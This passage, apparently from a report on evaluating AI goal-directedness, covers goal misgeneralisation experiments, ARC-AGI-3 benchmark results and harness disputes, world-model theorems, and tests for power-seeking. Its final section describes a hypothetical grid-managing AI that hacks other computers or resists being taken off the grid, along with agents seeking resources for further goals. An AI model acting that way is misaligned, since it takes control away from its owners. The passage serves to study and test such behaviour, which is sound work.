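Adding a few training levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to prevent the wrong one. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner then has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the mouse is within that margin, it may produce a corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that such an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

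Training can also minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the policy's score. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels will keep selecting those, however rare they are in the original mix. If training reduces the worst-case regret to 0.01, the mouse's average score on any mix of levels will be within 0.01 of the best possible average.

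The experiments used three tasks in small mazes. One had cheese in the corner, one had cheese that usually sat on a dish, and one had keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

- Standard training produced policies that pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks. About 1% was enough in the dish task. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly improved matters in CoinRun.
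- All the regret-based methods worked with 1% in the corner task. The most flexible one, when it knew the best possible score for each level, was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.
- When that method had to estimate the best possible score from experience, it did worse than standard training on keys and chests.

Given these thresholds, a developer's assurance that training included exceptions is of little use to a tester unless the developer also gives the number. The researchers also kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed while moving the cheese through 122 positions, and some well-trained policies failed only when the cheese was in certain places. A test with one or two new positions would easily miss these failures.

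### A procedure with separate scores

A low score on the true goal could mean that the system is pursuing something else or that it can't cope with the new levels. To tell these apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well each policy did on non-distinguishing levels, and how well it did on distinguishing levels if they scored it by the proxy goal. They never used the proxy goal in training. A tester can follow the same plan:

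1. Prepare new levels on which all the candidate goals call for the same actions, and use them to check ability.
2. Prepare a second set on which the goals call for different actions. Keep the size and difficulty similar.
3. Run the system on both sets and score every run on the second set once for each candidate goal.
4. Compare each score with how often a system that ignored the object in question would reach it by accident.

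| Ability check | Score for intended goal | Score for rival goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Well above baseline | Near baseline | It pursues the intended goal |
| Good | Near baseline | Well above baseline | It pursues the rival goal |
| Good | Near baseline | Near baseline | It collapses on the second set, or pursues a goal nobody listed |
| Poor | Any | Any | The test cannot yet show what it pursues |

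In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) placed two objects in mazes of 5 by 5 squares and recorded which one the agent reached first. An agent on its way to one object stepped by accident on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. They measured ability by the length of an episode, since a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random one took 96. This measure works even when the tester doesn't know which object the agent is after.

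For keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not easily define the proxy goal, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the mouse was collecting them for their own sake.

### The mouse and the yellow object

In ten runs at the T-junction with the cheese on the left, the system turned left nine times. Those results are about 43 million times more probable if it was seeking the cheese than if it had a habit of turning right.

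If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, any particular sequence with nine left turns and one right turn has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If it turns right with probability 0.9, the same sequence has probability 0.1⁹ × 0.9. The likelihood ratio is:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁹ / 9 = 9⁸ = 43,046,721

A tester who initially thought the habit was four times as likely should now favour "goes to the cheese" by nearly 11 million to one.

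The result is much weaker evidence against collapse. If the unfamiliar arrangement had made the mouse turn at random, the sequence would have had probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the ratio in favour of cheese-seeking is only about 40 to 1. Another ten runs with the same split would raise it to about 1,600 to 1. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs of a frozen network in the same corridor may be close to one run repeated, so the tester should vary the surroundings.

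Now suppose that the cheese is yellow and nothing else in the corridor is. "Goes to the yellow object" with probability 0.9 gives exactly the same probability to every run, so the likelihood ratio between it and "goes to the cheese" is 1. The test has shown that the mouse goes after something that moved, without identifying what it is. Two further settings would separate all three hypotheses:

| Setting | Chance of a right turn: habit | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the yellow object |
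|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese on the right, as in training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yellow cheese on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| White cheese on the left, yellow block on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| White cheese on the right, yellow block on the left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A T-junction is also a weak test of goal-directedness, because a reflex of turning towards the smell of cheese would produce the same nine left turns. In a maze, that reflex would often lead the mouse into a wall, so reaching cheese in many unfamiliar mazes is better evidence that the mouse chooses routes by where they lead.

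### Colour, shape and earlier training

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment similar to the example of the white cheese and the yellow block. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. So the agent seemed to be pursuing yellow things.

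Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with that comparison. The maze image is shrunk before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem. They then trained more than 1,000 agents.

Describing the agents as seeking "yellow" turned out to be too coarse. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. Many agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem and others preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. On a black background, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to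 prefer the yellow gem to a red line, as expected if they were detecting green. This preference explained 56% of the variation, so something else mattered too. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

These agents scored equally well in training, so a result for one version of a system may not hold for another trained the same way. Rare exceptions are also possible. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high ability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

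In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested many more combinations and asked whether an earlier stage of training still affects an agent's behaviour. Their goal objects came in three colours and four shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then retrained copies on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They ran each of the 108 agents for 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a new colour or shape.

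They first checked whether the agents' choices were coherent. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent's score for A is 1 higher than for B, and its score for B is 1 higher than for C, it should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data were then tested on the remaining pairs, and correctly predicted the object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of them, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between two such objects. We would expect an agent with goals to have a stable ranking, but so would a network that simply moves towards whatever most resembles its old target.

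After the second stage of training, the agents still placed some value on the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and the second object's other feature less, than they otherwise would have. A tester's list of candidate goals should therefore include the targets of earlier training stages, such as those language models go through.

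Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but the earlier maze agents had mostly followed colour. The two experiments used different objects, backgrounds and networks, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the result. Brown and Young used one random seed per agent and a single type of network, and they caution that their findings about shape reflect that type of network.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It has 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall. The model could help testers decide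 which settings to try first, though nobody has yet shown that it works outside these mazes.

Some candidate goals produce different answers only where the tester can't check them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but have no measurements of sunshine. An AI that reports what it believes and one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge correct could both earn full reward in training. The two may differ on sunshine, where the developers can't tell which answer is true. A tester could sometimes distinguish them by obtaining sunshine records that training never used.

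### Does failure count against having a goal?

People disagree about how to interpret a collapse. Adam Shimi argues in *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals* that failure alone shows little about a system's goals. AlphaGo consistently loses to AlphaZero, for example, but it is still trying to win at Go.

Shimi therefore proposes measuring how hard a system is trying to reach a goal, which he calls focus. He considers all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce, including partway through training, when the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The system has high focus if its policy is close to any of these, for example if the two choose different actions in only a few situations. A weak Go player would have high focus on winning because it plays like a system partway through being trained to win.

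Rohin Shah agreed that a goal-directed system needn't be fully competent, but he considers generalisation a key feature of goal-directedness, and Shimi's measure largely leaves it out. Shimi had suggested using a simple learning method that stores a separate value for each action in each situation. This method doesn't generalise from one situation to another, so its policies may be sensible in situations it has visited and arbitrary in all others. A system that behaved like this could still score highly on Shimi's measure.

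Shimi had also suggested continuing training until it had covered every situation at least once. Shah replied that this would penalise reasonable ignorance. For example, someone who wants to eat sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. A policy that had visited every situation would have avoided the fruit, so the person's choice would count as a lack of focus, even though trying the fruit was a sensible way to look for something sweet.

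Shimi accepted the fruit example and later said he was no longer convinced by his condition, though he still thought a wider range of learning methods would capture some generalisation. Another commenter suggested scoring the system in many environments and keeping its worst score, which would make focus much more like the test in this section. Shimi liked the idea, but noted that a broad goal always scores at least as high as a narrower goal it contains. For example, a system that only fetches bananas would look fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess".

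Shah's point seems to matter more for predicting a system after deployment, because a system whose efforts make sense only in familiar settings is unlikely to pursue its goal in new ones. Shimi's argument is a good reason not to count only successes. In a maze, the tester can also record how many of the agent's moves bring it closer to each candidate object and compare this with random movement. This would distinguish an agent that heads for the cheese but runs out of time from one that wanders.

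The tester should also find out why the behaviour collapsed. Turning the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down disrupted its vision, so its failure reveals little about what it would pursue if it could see properly. The tester could briefly train a copy on upside-down images, using only levels where the candidate goals agree so that the training doesn't favour one of them. If the copy soon recovers and then follows the misleading bot, the original agent had a goal it could not act on. Such retraining is often impractical for language models, so some measures instead compare what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow.

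## Testing whether the system can find its bearings in an unknown environment

The mice and platform-game agents in those tests already knew what their controls did. A test of orientation is more demanding because it puts the system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and checks whether it learns its way around. A goal-directed agent that can do this can pursue its goal in places where its training gave it no ready response.

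The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark of unfamiliar games, divides the task into four parts. A tester needs an observable sign of each:

| Stage | What the system does | Sign the tester can record |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Tries actions to find out what they do | It tries new actions more often than ones that have already had no effect |
| Modelling | Works out rules that predict the results | It correctly predicts the next screen before it acts |
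| Goal-setting | Works out what counts as success | It describes or heads for the winning state before reaching it |
| Planning and execution | Acts on what it has learned | It takes a short route, and changes it after a surprise |

The stages overlap, since a system often returns to exploring after a plan fails. A system can also win without going through all of them. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry used a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The two best entries both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance, without working out what the goal was. Counting only wins would overstate how well such a system can find its bearings.

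### The games and the human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

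The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only a basic understanding of objects, space and physics, and of the fact that some objects pursue goals. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

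The prompt tells AI models that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they can also see which level they are on. They therefore know that there is a goal and can tell when they have reached it, but have to work out which state of the grid counts as a win. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover a goal that somebody else chose, not what it would pursue without being asked to win.

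Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that any one person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level is the number of actions the upper-median player took among those who completed it, such as the third-best of five.

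### Scoring by actions

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The 1.15 limits how much it can gain by finding a shortcut. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having weight 1, level 2 weight 2, and so on. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

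(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

Another rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The number of actions is a reasonable measure of orientation because each action gives the system some experience of the environment. The system can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. But the count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan. To separate them, a tester can compare the number of actions in the system's first attempt with the number that someone who already understood the game would need. If the system takes 30 actions where 12 would be enough, it used up to 18 of them to find out how the level works or made mistakes with them.

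The Foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4%. An AI that runs out of actions just before winning scores 0, the same as one that learned nothing, so the tester also has to look at the recorded runs. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote out a correct strategy for each public game. They then had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning to find where each attempt went wrong.

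### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the paper. If every game had five levels, that would equal completing only the tutorial, at human pace, in about 4 of the 55 games the Foundation uses to test such models. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help.

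OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

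| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. If "none" means that the model did no hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the 61.5-point gain at that setting must have come from something else, probably the way the adapter handles long histories.

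In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

Newer models score at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. It gives only one score per model, so comparing these with Astra's two scores requires knowing which harness produced them.

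On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The two older benchmarks give the system examples from which to infer a rule, while in the ARC-AGI-3 games it has to get its own examples by acting. A good score on puzzles that come with examples is therefore poor evidence that a system can find its bearings in an unknown environment.

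### Which system did the benchmark test?

Both of Astra's results used the same bare model inside different systems, so which score applies depends on where the system boundary is drawn. OpenAI had already found a similar gap in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

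ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores need one standard setup so that people can compare models fairly. OpenAI instead wants the test to match how customers use the model. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system should follow OpenAI's approach and test it with the memory it will have in use. If that memory includes retained reasoning, testing without it could make the system look less able to orient itself than it is.

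A harness can also do part of the work the tester wants to measure. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own history. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The Foundation had asked for general harnesses but had given the designers only three games. The harnesses worked far better on some games than on others, which suggests that they contained some of the designers' knowledge of those three games.

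The extreme case is a program, released by the Foundation itself, that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Like the lookup table for noughts and crosses, it would fail if anything changed, and it could not start on a new game. The official leaderboard therefore reports only scores on games that the Foundation keeps private. Astra's 99.9% comes from such games, so its adapter is unlikely to contain solutions to them.

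Self-reported results deserve more caution. Claude Opus 5 has a self-reported score of 99.95% in the harness of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, but its official score is 30.16%. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho has 100% on the public games. Tycho can use a second program to build a working simulation of the game and test it against what has happened so far. A tester should confirm such results on games that the systems' designers have never seen.

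Even private games may be partly familiar to the system being tested. The Foundation believes that frontier models have trained on large numbers of tasks like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green, although the prompt didn't explain the colour code. Developers could also generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3. A system trained on enough of them might be applying a well-practised routine, in which case it would be a narrow optimiser with an unusually wide domain.

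### What small games show about other places

In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize argues that the games, like real tasks, demand dealing with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. After Astra's results, it also stressed that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. These claims can both be true because the games contain the same demands in a very simple form.

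In a deterministic game, one trial is often enough to learn what a button does. On a company's computer network, the same command might work on Monday and fail on Tuesday, its effects might take hours to appear, and some mistakes would be permanent. No level counter would confirm a correct guess about the goal. Success in the games is good evidence that a system can orient itself where feedback is quick and reliable, but weaker evidence that it can do so on such a network.

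A tester could fill part of this gap by building games in which one button works only 80% of the time, another takes effect ten moves later, or the level counter is missing. If a system does well in the ordinary games but much worse after one of these changes, the tester has found a limit that may matter in deployment.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This would be a serious problem if the prompts contained strategies for the games. But the adapter features that ARC Prize describes only help the model remember what it has seen and thought, and any agent needs some memory to learn its way around. The 62.7% score came from a harness without these features.

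Astra's notes are further evidence that it does more than guess. While playing, it used a shorthand to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. In a different harness, which let it write and run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and predict where patrols would go. Another program checked those predictions against what happened on screen. This is a direct sign of modelling, although ARC Prize notes that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools.

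Low scores are also hard to generalise from. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, but OpenAI cites a run in which it beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game may have been partly familiar to the model because it is a sequel, and the model played it using different software from the leaderboard test.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

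Astra's notes show its model of each game. If a system keeps no readable notes, a tester may still be able to recover its model from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, however it works inside.

Their agent receives a goal along with its observations and chooses actions. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. More complicated goals join these in sequence, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

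Richens and colleagues call an agent bounded if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time. The definition concerns only what the agent achieves, so the agent need not reason in any particular way or have consistent preferences.

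The world model consists of transition probabilities. For example, P might be the probability that a door opens when the robot pushes it. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each such probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 5, the fraction is 0.5 / (4 × 0.9), or 0.139, and its square root, the largest possible error, is 0.37. The estimate could lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87, which makes it nearly useless. At a depth of n = 50, the largest possible error falls to 0.11.

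| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 442 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 |

An agent that fails often must therefore still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Although the error in the last row is only 0.02, it is twice as large as the probability itself. So an agent can meet the definition while knowing almost nothing about rare events, including rare disasters.

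To recover the model, the tester gives the agent goals of the form "achieve A or B", where it cannot achieve both. Because the agent does nearly as well as possible, its first move towards A or B shows which it is more likely to achieve. If the maintenance robot sets off to find an engineer, the repair is probably less likely to succeed. One choice gives only a rough comparison, but the tester can narrow down the probability of a transition by using a series of goals whose odds all depend on it. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it uses only the agent's choices.

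Richens and colleagues recovered models from trained agents and measured the models' average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 4%, so an agent that can manage sequences four times as long would have a model with about half the error. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the competence assumption. This matters because a real agent may do well on average while failing completely at a few goals.

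Theorem 2 concerns a myopic agent, which is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its first action. No procedure can recover any useful estimate of the transition probabilities from this agent's choices. The agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. A system can therefore respond very well from moment to moment without containing the kind of model that long plans require.

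The theorem applies only to an agent that is already competent in its environment. The agent must observe that environment fully, the rules must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other, so no mistake is permanent. A robot that spent years learning one building would contain a model of that building but might be lost in the next one. The theorem shows that the agent has a model, but not that it can learn a new one, so it can't replace a test like ARC-AGI-3.

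The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. Whether a system uses such information to plan depends on its internals.

A tester could still adapt the method to study learning. They could put the agent in a simulator with known transition probabilities, let it explore, and ask the same either-or questions after 10, 100 and 1,000 moves, using a fresh copy each time. If the estimates of those probabilities move towards the true values, the agent is learning how the environment works. Early estimates would carry no guarantee of accuracy, because the agent wouldn't yet be competent.

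### Checking one transition at a time

Few systems are competent at every goal, even within a single environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed standard, an agent that is not optimal, and whose actions depend only on its current state and goal, will fall short on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound over repeated steps. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best one to complete a step, and a goal requires completing that step 100 times, the agent is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as likely to achieve the goal.

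They therefore check one transition at a time. This suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order. An agent can be completely wrong about the rest of the site and still submit the order correctly.

Suppose a door opens 72% of the time when a robot pushes it, and a tester wants to know whether the robot's choices reflect this. The robot will push the door nine times. The tester asks the robot to choose between two targets, the door opening exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times, and repeats the question for every r from 0 to 8. The robot signals each choice with its first action.

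With a probability of 0.72, seven openings are more likely than either six or eight. A perfect robot therefore picks the higher number until the choice is between seven and eight, and then picks seven. This switch places the probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and the procedure uses the midpoint, 0.75, as its estimate. If the robot's chance of success may be 10% below the best possible, the same answers give a wider range, from about 0.68 to 0.82, and the robot passes because 0.72 lies within that range.

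For failure rates below 0.5, Lu and colleagues prove that the error for a certified transition is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound gives 0.14 at depth 5 and 0.04 at depth 50, compared with 0.37 and 0.11 from the earlier theorem. Its second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the earlier bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530, though few real agents are likely to be reliable at that depth.

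The certification procedure needs the true probability as an input, because it checks whether that value lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. A tester can use the procedure in a simulator, or for a step they have measured many times. Like the earlier theorem, it tests knowledge the agent already has, so it cannot show how the agent would behave in an environment that is new to both the agent and the tester.

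### Not trying and not managing

A system that fails in an unknown environment may be unable to find its way, or may be able to but not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

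Here E[R] is the model's average result, E[R₀] is the average from random actions, and E[R*] is the best possible average for a system with the same relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would show that the tester had underestimated the model's abilities.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm if it takes the same care throughout, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65. The 0.2 cm gap between 17.3 and 17.5 doesn't lower the score,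 because that gap reflects the model's ability.

To estimate E[R*], the researchers first asked each model to do nothing but estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors of this kind to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They treated the other tasks in a similar way:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
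|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting text | The same, and building a given arrangement |
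| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights beforehand | All of the above |

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 30 runs per task with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall slightly short in information gathering and the combined task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and longer conversations did not explain this decline. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower.

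No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

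The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Except among the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test where a tower fell and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable tendency, although every task involved stacking blocks. Encouragement had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

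These numbers are for models from early 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. The code is public, so a tester can run the tasks on a current model instead of assuming that it has the same weakness.

The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest at the small tasks. If it measures carelessly there as well, its estimated ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no goal, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief, for example, and a model that saves time on measurements may be pursuing that aim at the expense of the tower.

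The same comparison can help to explain a failure in an unfamiliar game. The tester can supply different parts of the solution and see when the system begins to succeed:

| What the tester supplies | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|
| The rules and the winning condition | Plan and carry out the moves |
| The rules only | Work out what counts as winning, then plan |
| A recording of another player exploring | Work out the rules and the winning condition, then plan |
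| Nothing | All of this, and choose what to explore |

A system that wins with the recording but fails without it can learn from evidence but doesn't collect enough of it. To find out why, the tester can ask a fresh copy only to explore and report what every control does. The original might have tried three controls and then repeated the same move until its actions ran out. If the copy tries the controls thoroughly, the original could have explored but didn't. If the copy explores just as badly, the original probably lacked the ability, although a system that made little effort at both tasks would give the same result.

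## What counts as seeking influence

A system that can learn how an unknown environment works can also learn who controls what there and how to gain control itself, but it may have no tendency to seek control. To test for that tendency, we have to distinguish seeking influence from having it and from using it because a task calls for it, since these can look similar in a log.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. The system has influence because its owners gave it control of the grid, and it uses that influence whenever it directs electricity to a town, as its task requires. It would be seeking influence if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid. In Carlsmith's example, faulty objectives make the system send electricity to only one of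 two towns during certain storms. This harms the other town, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep control.

Carlsmith and Ngo worry mainly about systems that actively seek influence. Owners who notice a problem can take influence away from a system that doesn't defend it, but a system that seeks influence would work against them. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue them whatever its ultimate goal is.

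A test should therefore detect whether a system acquires or keeps such things because they help with a further goal. In an OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes, two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock away ramps the seekers could have used to get past their defences. This looks like controlling a resource for a further purpose, though the hiders may just have learned a routine of locking ramps. A tester could make the ramps useless to the seekers and see whether the hiders still locked them away.

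A system might also value power for its own sake, and would then take it even when it had no other use for it. Carlsmith cites Ngo's discussion of how this could happen if gaining power had been correlated with good performance in training.

### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems whose abilities include agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. For strategic awareness, that model must represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world reasonably accurately. A strategically aware system could describe what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could. It must also use this knowledge when it plans, so a language model that describes both outcomes well but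 doesn't use that knowledge when it acts doesn't meet the requirement.
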